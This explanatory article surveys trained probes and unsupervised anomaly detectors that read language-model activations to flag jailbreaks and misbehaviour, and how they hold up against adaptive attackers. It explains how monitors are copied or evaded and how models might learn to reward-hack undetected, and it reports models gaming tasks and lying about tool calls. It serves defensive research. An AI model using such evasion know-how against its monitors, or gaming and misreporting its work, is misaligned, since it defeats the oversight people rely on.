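# Unsupervised and trained internal detectors under adaptive attack

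## What is an internal detector, and what makes an adversary adaptive?

An internal detector is a program that reads the numbers, called activations, that a language model computes while processing text, and raises an alarm when they suggest misuse or misbehaviour. Much of the research concerns jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a safety-trained model to produce output it would normally refuse. The usual alternative is a guard model, a second language model that reads only the text of prompts or responses and classifies it against a safety policy. An internal detector instead uses the monitored model's interpretation of the text, which can still reveal a harmful request after an attacker has disguised the wording. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) listed internal activations as one of four "oversight surfaces" of an AI system; another is the model's written reasoning.

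Internal detectors mainly read a model's activations. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates every vector, mixing in information from the tokens before it. The vectors at each layer and token are the activations. A 100-token prompt in a model with 32 layers yields 3,200 of them, so whoever builds a detector has to choose which to read. Many detectors use only the last token of the prompt, because its vector includes information from the tokens before it. Others average over all the tokens of the response. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, call the first kind input-based monitors and the second kind generation-based monitors. Some detectors instead read token probabilities, or gradients, which measure how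 a loss would change if the model's weights changed slightly.

### From a score to an alarm

Whatever it reads, a detector boils it down to one number. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write this score as $s(x;R)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $R$ is any reference data the detector relies on. $R$ may be empty. To turn the score into a decision, the defender collects a set $C$ of harmless prompts, scores them all, and picks a threshold that only a chosen share $\alpha$ of them exceed:

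$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\left(\{s(x;R) : x \in C\}\right)$$

Here $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the quantile with a share $1-\alpha$ of the scores below it. The detector raises an alarm when $s(x;R) > \tau_\alpha$.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags, and recall is the share of harmful inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Defenders normally fix the false-positive rate and accept the resulting recall because, as Bailey and colleagues note, they have plenty of harmless traffic to calibrate on but may have no sample of future attacks. Bailey and colleagues fix the rate at 1%, since few services could tolerate a monitor that rejects 10% of legitimate requests. Even a 1% rate produces 10,000 false alarms a day on a service that receives a million harmless prompts daily.

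Many papers report a different metric, the AUROC, the area under the curve of recall plotted against the false-positive rate. It equals the chance that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC can be high even when recall is poor at low false-positive rates, because it averages recall over every false-positive rate, including rates too high to be acceptable in practice. For example, if every attack scores above 95% of harmless prompts and below the remaining 5%, the AUROC is 0.95 but recall at a 1% false-positive rate is zero.

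Something close to this happens in practice. Tehabsim and colleagues tested several detectors on twelve families of published jailbreaks, including MTK, which was introduced in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Against one jailbreak family on Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 but caught only one prompt in 500 with the threshold set for 5% false positives. On Llama-2, its recall for the same family rose from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate moved from 5.4% to 7.6%, because the attack scores sat in a narrow band just under the threshold. At 1% false positives, no internal detector in the study averaged more than 42% recall across the twelve families on any of the four models.

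A threshold's false-positive rate can also change with the prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold for 5% false positives on a curated set of instructions, but on real users' prompts it flagged between 12% and 27% of the harmless ones, depending on the model. "Recall at 1% false positives" therefore means little unless the reader knows which harmless prompts were used to set the threshold.

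### What "unsupervised" can mean

A trained probe is a small classifier fitted to activations with labels such as harmful or harmless. An unsupervised detector learns without labelled attacks, though researchers use "unsupervised", "training-free" and similar terms for at least three different setups.

In the strictest sense, an unsupervised detector fits nothing except a threshold, which is set using harmless data. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) tracks the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, from token to token at intermediate layers. A perplexity filter, which flags text that a language model rates as improbable, is also unsupervised in this sense.

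A looser sense covers anomaly detectors, which learn what ordinary traffic looks like and flag whatever lies far from it. The standard example uses the Mahalanobis distance. The defender computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the activations from ordinary prompts, and scores a new activation $h$ by its squared distance

$$D(h) = (h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu).$$

Because of the covariance, a step away from the mean adds little to the distance in a direction where ordinary activations vary widely, and a lot in a direction where they hardly vary. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) applies this distance to fifteen numbers derived from the refusal direction, a direction in activation space associated with the model declining a request. Calibrating this detector requires no jailbreak examples.

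In the loosest sense of "unsupervised", a detector can use examples labelled harmful, as long as none of them are attacks. MTK, for example, keeps a bank of 800 harmless prompts and 800 plainly harmful requests, none of which are jailbreaks. At each layer, it ranks the whole bank by closeness to the new prompt and records the ranks of the nearest harmless examples. An anomaly detector fitted only to the rank sequences of harmless prompts then scores the new prompt's sequence.

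MTK differs only slightly from a trained probe. Tehabsim and colleagues trained an ordinary linear probe on the same 1,600 prompts that MTK uses. The probe uses the labels to fit a boundary between the two groups, and MTK uses them to compute its ranks, but both get the same information about harm. Trained probes can also be built without jailbreaks, as unsupervised detectors are. Bailey and colleagues trained theirs on harmful requests that included no jailbreaks.

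The labels in MTK's bank are not incidental, either. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 harmful examples with prompts built like the jailbreak family that MTK had missed on Llama-3. Recall on that family went from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall on the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. A comparable swap using ordinary harmful requests changed almost nothing. (This breaks MTK's own rule against attack examples, of course, but it does show how far the choice of labelled examples steers the detector.)

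A detector can be supervised even if it involves no optimisation. One baseline in *SALLIE* (2026) only averages activations at each layer, giving one "prototype" for attacks and one for benign inputs, but it needs labelled attacks to do this. Papers can also describe the same detector differently. *HiddenDetect* (2025) calls its own method "tuning-free". *SALLIE* describes that method as measuring deviation from benign reference points, whereas Zhang and colleagues describe it as measuring similarity to a refusal vector and list it among the detectors that need jailbreak data.

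It seems better, then, to place detectors on a scale from a bare formula to a classifier trained on thousands of labelled attacks, and to state what data went into each one. An attacker would also want to know this, because it determines how much work it takes to rebuild the detector.

### What the attacker knows

An adaptive adversary uses knowledge of the detector to construct or choose the attack. The idea comes from research on image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defined an adaptive attack as one made after the defence "has been completely specified" and using knowledge of that defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) added that such attacks need to be tailored to each defence, so a standard set of tests cannot replace them.

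*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact criterion for attacks on language model monitors. An attack is adaptive if the attacker used a score or verdict from the detector, or from some version of it, to build or select the attack. By this definition, someone who keeps rewording a prompt until the model stops refusing is adapting to the model but not to the detector. This matters when reading results, because many sophisticated automated attacks are non-adaptive in this sense.

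How much an adaptive adversary can do depends on access, and there are roughly three levels:

- **Knows the method only.** The attacker has read how the detector works and can build a substitute, but never touches the deployed one. Aremu and colleagues call this the no-box setting.
- **Can query the detector.** The attacker submits inputs to the deployed detector and observes its scores or verdicts, without seeing inside. This is black-box access.
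- **Holds everything.** The attacker has the model's weights, its gradients and the detector itself. Zhang and colleagues assume this white-box adversary when they stress-test detectors.

An attacker can have access to the model without access to the detector. Aremu and colleagues give their attacker the base model and unlimited queries to the deployed version, but no feedback from the detector. A provider can withhold this feedback by logging alarms silently for later review. If it instead blocks flagged responses immediately, each block reveals the detector's verdict to any user who can tell it from an ordinary refusal.

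White-box tests are perhaps best read as a worst case, because an attacker who had both the model and the detector could run the model without the detector. The tests are still informative, because a detector that withstands them should also withstand weaker attackers, and because a provider can't be sure how much of the system will leak.

All of this assumes that the attacker is a user who controls only the prompt. The US standards body NIST (2025) also classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage of the system's life at which they happen, which matters a great deal for internal detectors. A user attacks a finished model, but someone who can influence training may change which activations accompany harmful behaviour before the defender fits a detector to them. Bailey and colleagues further distinguish adversaries who fully control training from those who can only insert examples into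 the training data. Results about one of these adversaries are weak evidence about the others.

### Harmful output and no alarm

A user who attacks a monitored model must get it to produce harmful output without triggering the detector. A prompt that evades the detector is useless if the model refuses it. If the model complies but the detector is triggered, the attack has also failed, or has at least alerted the provider.

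How good a detector can be depends largely on whether the two conditions conflict. Bailey and colleagues describe the possibilities geometrically. If harmful behaviour always required activations along one direction, a probe reading that direction would be impossible to fool. If many different regions of activation space lead to the same behaviour, an attacker can evade a detector that covers only some of them by using the others. *Revisiting JBShield* argues that the conditions inherently conflict because the attacker has to suppress the refusal direction to get an answer, but has to keep the refusal measurements similar to those of a harmless prompt to avoid detection. This argument gives a reason why evasion should be hard, but only a test can show how hard it is.

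Such a test needs a measure that covers both conditions. Zhang and colleagues multiply the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get harmful output, by the share that the detector misses:

$$\text{joint evasion} = \text{attack success} \times (1 - \text{recall})$$

In one of their tests, adaptive attacks on Llama-2 succeeded 81% of the time and HiddenDetect caught 4% of them. That gives 0.81 × (1 − 0.04) ≈ 0.78, so about 78 attempts in 100 both worked and went unnoticed. (They had set the threshold for 5% false positives, and the rate on the test prompts came out at 9%, so the detector missed these attacks despite a threshold more lenient to the defender than planned.)

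The product equals the true joint rate only if the detector is as likely to catch successful attacks as failed ones. The error is small at the extremes. With 81 successes and 4 alarms in 100 attempts, the true figure must lie between 77 and 81. In the middle, the error can be large. With 70% success and 75% recall, the product is 17.5%, but the true rate could be anywhere from zero, if the detector catches every successful attack, to 25%. Aremu and colleagues avoid the problem by computing their evasion rate, the share the detector misses at a fixed false-positive rate, over harmful responses only. Multiplying that by the share of attempts that produce harm gives the exact joint rate.

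Even then, someone has to decide what counts as harmful. Tehabsim and colleagues manually checked 40 responses that an automated judge had marked as harmful, and only 3 met a stricter standard of actionable harm. They therefore treat their recall figures as detection of attack prompts and make no claim about how much harm the detectors would prevent.

### Why a fixed set of attacks does not settle the matter

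Most published figures for detectors come from collections of known jailbreaks. Poor results on these collections reveal weaknesses, since a detector that misses old attacks is unlikely to do better against new ones built to evade it. Good results are much weaker evidence of robustness. They depend heavily on which attacks and harmless prompts are in the test. Bailey and colleagues' logistic-regression probes caught over 90% of the median type of ordinary jailbreak at 1% false positives, while Tehabsim and colleagues' linear probe averaged between 19% and 42%, depending on the model. More importantly, nobody wrote those jailbreaks to evade the detector being tested. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the defences it examined had shown near-zero attack success in their original tests but failed once the attacks took the defence into account.

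Trained and unsupervised detectors therefore have to be compared under adaptive attack, where first intuitions about them conflict. A trained probe gives the attacker a definite target because it is a fixed function, often a single direction in activation space, and anyone who has it can check each candidate prompt against it. Hiding the probe's weights offers limited protection because, as Aremu and colleagues note, an attacker who trains a new probe finds much the same direction.

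A public statistic, on the other hand, has no weights to hide, so anyone with the formula and the model can compute exactly the score that the provider computes. The threshold may stay private, but an attacker can allow for that by leaving a margin. Anomaly detectors fall somewhere in between, since a good copy requires traffic resembling the provider's. Providers can prevent an exact copy by building a secret key into the detector. Both intuitions concern how easily an attacker can copy the detector. Evading it while still obtaining a harmful answer is a separate problem, and its difficulty may well differ between the two kinds.

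## How do trained probes work, and where are they used?

A trained probe is usually a small piece of arithmetic applied to one activation at a time. The simplest kind needs only two averages. Take the mean activation $\mu_1$ of some harmful examples and the mean $\mu_0$ of some harmless ones, and subtract:

$$w = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

This vector is the difference-of-means direction. The score of a new activation $h$ is the dot product $w^\top h$, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. The score grows as $h$ moves from the harmless group towards the harmful one. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire used this method on simple synthetic code examples to find a direction for reward hacking, which is when a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task.

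The difference of means takes no account of how much activations vary. If one entry swings widely in both groups, its two averages will differ somewhat by chance, and the direction will include that noise. Logistic regression can learn to give such an entry little weight. It turns the score into a probability of harm,

$$p(h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and training adjusts $w$ and the constant $b$ to minimise a loss of $-\log p(h)$ on each harmful example and $-\log(1-p(h))$ on each harmless one.

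Both of these probes are linear: a given entry of $h$ pushes the score the same way whatever the other entries are. A small neural network can make the effect of one entry depend on another. With one hidden layer, its score is

$$s(h) = v^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(Ah + c) + b,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the matrix $A$, the vectors $v$ and $c$, and the constant $b$. Even this is tiny next to a language model. The hidden layers in Google DeepMind's probes are 100 units wide.

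### From activation to verdict

Real activations have thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the steps. Suppose the harmless examples average $(1, 0, 2)$ and the harmful ones $(3, 1, 1)$, so that $w = (2, 1, -1)$. The point halfway between the two averages has a dot product of 3 with $w$, and subtracting 3 from every score puts the natural boundary at zero. A token with activation $(4, 1, 0)$ then scores

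$$2 \cdot 4 + 1 \cdot 1 - 1 \cdot 0 - 3 = 6,$$

which is well on the harmful side.

A prompt has many tokens, but the defender needs one verdict for the whole prompt. Suppose a six-token prompt gets the scores −3, −1, 6, 4, −2 and −3. The table shows four ways to pool them, where $s_t$ is the score of token $t$ and $T$ is the number of tokens. The last column shows the results after adding 94 harmless tokens, each scoring −3, to the end of the prompt.

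| Pooling rule | Formula | Six tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | $s_T$ | −3 | −3 |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t s_t$ | 0.17 | −2.81 |
| Moving average | $\max_t e_t$, with $e_t = \frac{1}{2}s_t + \frac{1}{2}e_{t-1}$ and $e_0 = 0$ | 3.19 | 3.19 |
| Two-token sliding window | $\max_t \frac{1}{2}(s_{t-1} + s_t)$ | 5 | 5 |

With the threshold at zero, the mean only just flags the short prompt and misses the long one, because the harmless tokens drown out the two harmful ones. The moving average and the sliding window flag both. (The toy example is unfair to the last-token rule, because a real last token also reflects the earlier ones.)

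To make the last token more informative, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, appended a question asking whether the prompt contained harmful biological information and read the activation at its end. They call this a suffix probe. Processing the extra words took roughly 3% of the monitored model's computation, compared with about 0.1% for a probe that only reuses existing activations.

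Attention pooling lets the probe learn which tokens to count. A second learned vector $q$ gives each token a weight, and the pooled score is the weighted average:

$$\sum_t a_t s_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q^\top h_t}}{\sum_j e^{q^\top h_j}}$$

The attention weights add up to one, so in a very long prompt, hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens with tiny weights may still together outweigh a few harmful ones. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tried two remedies at Google DeepMind. One, called MultiMax, takes the highest-scoring token for each of several learned value vectors and adds up the scores. The other computes the attention-weighted average within each ten-token window and keeps the highest average.

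Taking a maximum has its own drawback, because a longer harmless prompt has more chances to contain a token or window with an unusually high score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* shows both problems. The team trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, using mostly short prompts, and tested them on other material that included prompts of up to about a million tokens.

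| Detector | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% |
| Attention probe, sliding window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
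| Gemini 2.5 Flash as guard model | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% |

The two linear probes share a training recipe and differ only in how they pool the scores. Changing the pooling cut the share of long attacks missed from 99% to under 2%, but it also led the probe to flag more than one in eight ordinary long prompts. The windowed attention probe did well on both measures, and the team selected it for further work. An automated search with AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, tried about 2,500 probe designs and also arrived at max pooling.

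### Layers, cost and training on whole conversations

Designers also have to choose whether a probe reads one layer or combines several. Kramár and colleagues read a single layer from the middle of the model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead concatenated the activations from all layers and fitted one linear probe to the result, which amounts to giving each layer its own direction and adding the scores. This worked best in their tests, and using fewer layers consistently made the probe worse.

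Even a probe that reads every layer takes little compute. A linear probe needs one multiplication and one addition per entry, so with $L$ layers and $d$ entries per layer it takes about $2Ld$ operations per token. For 46 layers of 4,096 entries, that is about 377,000 operations. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Training is less straightforward, because labels usually cover a whole conversation while a probe in use has to score each token as the model writes it. A harmful exchange may open with exactly the same words as a harmless one. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm on those opening words, although they are innocent. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues deal with this by averaging the scores over 16-token windows and weighting the loss at each position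 by

$$\omega_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\bar z_j/\tau}},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the windowed score and $\tau$ is a constant that they set to 1. The positions with the highest scores get most of the weight. In a harmful exchange the probe can therefore score the innocent opening low without penalty, so long as some later stretch scores high. In a harmless exchange, a confident alarm anywhere incurs a heavy loss. Both the averaging and the weighting reduced the number of attacks that got through, and using them together worked best.

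### What labels buy

Training uses labels to find which of the thousands of directions in activation space the probe should read. As an idealised example of how much this can help, suppose harmless activations have 4,096 entries that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and harmful requests shift the average by 4 along one direction. A probe that reads this direction catches 95% of harmful requests at a 1% false-positive rate.

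A Mahalanobis detector fitted to the same harmless traffic has to add up squared deviations in all 4,096 directions. The total averages 4,096 for harmless inputs, with a standard deviation of about 91. The harmful shift adds only 16 to it, so the detector catches less than 2% of harmful requests at the same false-positive rate. (Real activations are far from independent, and a designer can shrink the problem by choosing a few informative numbers in advance, so the gap in practice may be much smaller.)

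A modest number of labeled examples can be enough to train a probe. Kramár and colleagues used 3,175 prompts, 1,969 of them attacks. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained Anthropic's probes on far more examples, most of them synthetic, but found no benefit from using more than about a quarter of them.

### What labels cost

In the same calculation, a trained probe fails if a new kind of harmful request shifts the activations at right angles to the learned direction. The probe's score doesn't change, so its recall falls to 1%, the same as its false-positive rate. The defender's examples therefore determine which harms the probe can detect.

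Some of the failures in the table above are of this kind. The attention probe trained without long prompts missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones. An attention probe trained with long prompts missed only 1.3% of long attacks, but its training cost 22 times as much. Better pooling fixed most of the long-prompt problem without new data, but the selected probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, a category with only 41 training examples.

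A probe may also learn a feature of the dataset that merely correlates with harm. If each activation has more entries than there are training examples, a linear probe can almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if they are random. Good performance on the training set is then no evidence that the probe has found anything related to harm.

The most obvious feature a probe might learn by accident is the topic. Kramár and colleagues tested for this with "hard negatives", which are harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain a famous data breach. Their selected probe flagged 6.7% of the short ones, about ten times the rate for ordinary prompts. The linear probe with a moving average caught 95% of multi-turn attacks, but apparently by flagging most long discussions of security, whatever their purpose. It also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations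 about security. That 75% is a rough figure because there were probably only 61 such conversations, given that the reported percentages are all multiples of 1/61.

Guard models make this mistake too. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14% of the short hard negatives, twice as many as the selected probe. These results partly reflect the team's choice of thresholds, which it set with a formula that counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as one on a hard negative. By contrast, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that the probe in Anthropic's classifiers flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the guard models did.

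Researchers can check what a direction represents by looking at which text from outside the training set activates it. Goodfire searched internet text for the passages that most strongly activated its reward-hacking direction, which came from code. The results included a passage about computer makers designing machines to do well on speed tests and one about an image-translation system that cheated by hiding information in its output. Neither resembles a coding exercise, so the direction seems to represent something broader than a quirk of the training examples. However, this check can't rule out that the direction misses many cases.

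### Screening users' requests

Google has deployed probes that detect cyberattack requests in public versions of Gemini. The main argument for using probes is their low cost. Kramár and colleagues report a weighted error rate across all test sets of 2.6% for the selected probe, 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.2% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. They describe their best probes as better than the language models in one place and comparable in another, and these figures support "comparable". Using the probe first and passing only its uncertain cases to Flash gave a lower error rate than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide.

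The evidence on attacks is weaker. For a test set named "adaptive red teaming", Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request as a story, and a second automated check confirmed that the responses were harmful. The selected probe missed 42% of these prompts and Flash missed 21%. The rewriting took a single step with no feedback from the probe, so it was not adaptive in the sense used here. The team had also tried an iterative attacker that was told whether each attempt had succeeded, and found it no better than the simple rewrite. They published no test against an attacker who had the probe itself. Kramár and colleagues concede that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks".

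Anthropic's work on probes grew out of its Constitutional Classifiers, guard models trained on synthetic examples that other models wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden content. Such guard models are expensive to run. For example, screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku raised Sonnet's running cost by about 25%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained several detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts to find a cheaper way to detect requests for help with biological weapons.

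Anthropic's moving-average probe added roughly 0.1% to the main model's compute and did about as well as, or slightly better than, a separate classifier that uses 2% as much compute as the main model. Anthropic's compute figures are illustrative because the real ones are confidential. The mean-pooled probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier tested, which used 0.6%. Retraining only the last layer of the main model as a classifier used about 4% and slightly outperformed a separate classifier that used 25%. All these comparisons average recall over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, so they rank the detectors but don't give recall at any one threshold.

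Nobody in that study knowingly attacked the probes. About 2,500 of the test prompts came from human attackers, but they had attacked other models and didn't know about the new detectors or have access to them. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues acknowledge this and add that probes could perform relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they sit inside the model that the attacker is manipulating.

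The successor system, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses an all-layer linear probe as its first stage. The probe scores every exchange as the model writes and sends suspicious ones to a guard model fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for those exchanges is a weighted sum of the probe's score (55%) and the guard model's (45%). In a month-long trial on real traffic, starting in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. The system used about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier guard model that read every exchange in full.

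A probe of this design was tested alone on an earlier version of the model, with its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public dataset of real chats. It let through about 1.4% of attacks from a fixed collection of roughly 7,000 exchanges by human red-teamers, whom the company pays to look for weaknesses. This nearly matched the Haiku-based guard model.

The company also ran a live test of the full system. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts, with bounties of up to $35,000. They found one high-risk vulnerability, defined as an attack that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in substantial detail, and none that worked on all eight. An earlier version without a probe had five such vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 1.7 on average, and one or none almost half the time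 by chance. The test therefore shows that the system is hard to break, but provides little evidence that the probe made it harder.

These red-teamers knew they faced a defended system and could presumably learn from blocked attempts, so the exercise is a reasonable black-box test of the probe and guard model together. None of the published tests gave the attacker access to the probe's weights or score, so they don't show whether the probe would withstand a white-box attack.

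### Watching the model itself

OpenAI uses probes against a different threat, misaligned or unauthorised behaviour by its own AI agents. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a monitoring system in which activation probes are "Layer 0". The later stages are, in order, a reviewer based on a language model, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and a human response. As in Anthropic's system, the detector that needs the least compute runs first.

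The suspected adversary here is the monitored model, which can learn to evade the probe without access to its code. If training penalised the model whenever an alarm went off, it could learn to keep misbehaving in ways that raise no alarm. OpenAI treats this as a separate problem. It also tests the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits internal traffic and red-teams the system. Because the system has so many layers, red-teaming it does not by itself show how well the probes alone would withstand an adversary who knew them.

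Reward hacking is a natural target for such monitoring because it is common. Goodfire found it in 50% to 96% of the runs it examined, across three leading open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) and three benchmarks for agents. Its probes caught cases that language models reading the agents' written reasoning had missed, and they generalized well beyond their training data. Goodfire also argues that having a second language model judge every output would be slow and prohibitively expensive, whereas probes can run in real time. However, runs on ordinary benchmarks provide little evidence about evasion, because they give a model no incentive to evade a probe.

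*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) tested an activation monitor on versions of Falcon, Llama and Qwen with 7 or 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on data containing different shares of reward hacking. It compared the monitor's classifications with GPT-4o's judgments of the finished answers. For models trained on some hacking data, the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. The average probability of hacking that the monitor assigned generally rose with the share of hacking data, but the F1 score did not rise steadily in every model family.

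This kind of F1 score measures agreement with GPT-4o. If the monitor detected hacking that GPT-4o missed in the text, the detection would count as a false alarm, so the comparison can't show the advantage that Goodfire reports for probes. A test against an informed adversary would also require training the model to hack without raising the monitor's score, rather than only fine-tuning it to hack.

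## How do detectors work without labelled attacks?

Without labelled attacks, a designer has to guess what an attack will look like inside the model. Most detectors rely on one of two guesses. The first is that attacks will be unusual, so measuring distance from ordinary traffic should detect them. The second is that attacks will trigger part of the model's safety training, leaving traces of a refusal even when the model answers.

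### Improbable text

Token probabilities give the simplest measure of unusualness. A language model assigns a probability to every token given the ones before it, and the perplexity of a text with $T$ tokens is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right).$$

Perplexity is higher when a text's tokens are less probable. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. A perplexity filter assumes that attacks are improbable as text, which was reasonable for early automated jailbreaks because they contained strings of meaningless tokens. But *Revisiting JBShield* notes that other jailbreaks are fluent prose.

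Averaging over tokens also hides short anomalies, just as it does in a mean-pooled probe. If a 100-token prompt has a perplexity of 20, replacing five tokens with ones that each have a probability of 1/10,000 raises the perplexity only to 27. Replacing fifty would raise it to 447.

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model to predict both the user's and the assistant's messages in safe conversations, and used its perplexity as an anomaly score. The score worked fairly well on extremely sycophantic replies, where flattering words raise the perplexity throughout. It did badly on conversations in which the assistant lies about a function call, because only a few tokens are unusual.

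Without fine-tuning, a perplexity filter is unsupervised in the strictest sense. Fine-tuning makes it an anomaly detector, because the training data then define what counts as ordinary.

A detector can also use the probabilities that the monitored model assigns to its own reply. In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) found that the distributions of these probabilities differ between jailbreaks and harmless prompts. Their detector puts an affirmative instruction before the input and looks for that difference. This method assumes that the model reacts differently to jailbreaks, so it can apply even when the prompt is fluent.

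### Distance from ordinary activations

The Mahalanobis distance measures unusualness in activations. Suppose a detector reads two features, each with mean 0 and variance 1 in ordinary traffic, and suppose the two tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. Then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

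and the squared distance of an activation $(x, y)$ from the mean is

$$D = \frac{x^2 - 1.6xy + y^2}{0.36}.$$

An activation at $(2, 2)$ has $D = 1.6/0.36 \approx 4.4$. An activation at $(1, -1)$ is half as far from the mean in a straight line, but it has $D = 3.6/0.36 = 10$ because one feature is above its mean while the other is below, which is rare in ordinary traffic. If both features rose together, the activation would have to reach $(3, 3)$ to score as high.

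If ordinary activations follow a two-dimensional bell curve, 1% of them score above 9.2. A threshold of 9.2 flags $(1, -1)$, although neither feature is unusual by itself, and does not flag $(2, 2)$.

The detector assumes that ordinary traffic forms a single cluster and that attacks fall outside it in directions where ordinary traffic varies little. Fitting the detector requires no examples of harm, but it can require a lot of ordinary traffic. For activations with 4,096 entries, the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers, and it can't be inverted unless the defender has at least 4,097 examples or adds a correction.

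Other anomaly detectors use the same reference data but measure anomalies differently. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) compared the Mahalanobis distance with several alternatives. One was the local outlier factor, which compares how densely activations cluster around a new activation and around its neighbours. Another used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation using a few features from a large dictionary, and counted the active features that had never appeared in trusted data.

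The test models in that work come from the research group EleutherAI, which fine-tuned language models to answer questions accurately when a prompt began with "Alice:" and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob:". The detector has to tell the two modes apart without labelled examples of both. The researchers can check its answers because they know exactly when the model's behaviour changes. Some detectors did well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks.

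### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The first, $f$, compresses an activation into a short code, and the second, $g$, tries to rebuild the activation from the code. The defender trains both on ordinary activations to minimise the reconstruction error, which then serves as the anomaly score:

$$s(h) = \lVert h - g(f(h)) \rVert^2.$$

The assumption is that a short code has room only for the patterns of ordinary traffic, so the networks will rebuild anything else badly. The simplest autoencoder for the two-feature example would use a single number as its code, the position along the diagonal. It would rebuild $(3, 3)$ with an error of 0 and $(1, -1)$ with an error of 2, although their Mahalanobis distances are equally high. A linear autoencoder's error therefore doesn't measure how far an activation has moved in a familiar direction. Nonlinear networks can follow a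 curved cloud, which the Mahalanobis distance cannot, but they are not guaranteed to rebuild unfamiliar activations badly.

*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* describes a detector that uses the reconstruction error of an autoencoder fitted to the internal representations of safe inputs. JailDAM, another detector for vision-language models, also uses reconstruction error but doesn't need access to the monitored model's hidden states. Like the Mahalanobis distance, an autoencoder trained only on safe inputs serves as an anomaly detector.

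### What anomaly scores catch

The broadest comparison of these methods is MAAD, a benchmark by Feng, Srivastava, Dragan and Laidlaw that goes beyond jailbreaks. *Revisiting JBShield* reports that Mahalanobis distance was the strongest baseline overall across the benchmark's seven kinds of misalignment. The same four researchers published the MOOD benchmark, apparently a later version of MAAD, in May 2026, and its results show how well that baseline performs.

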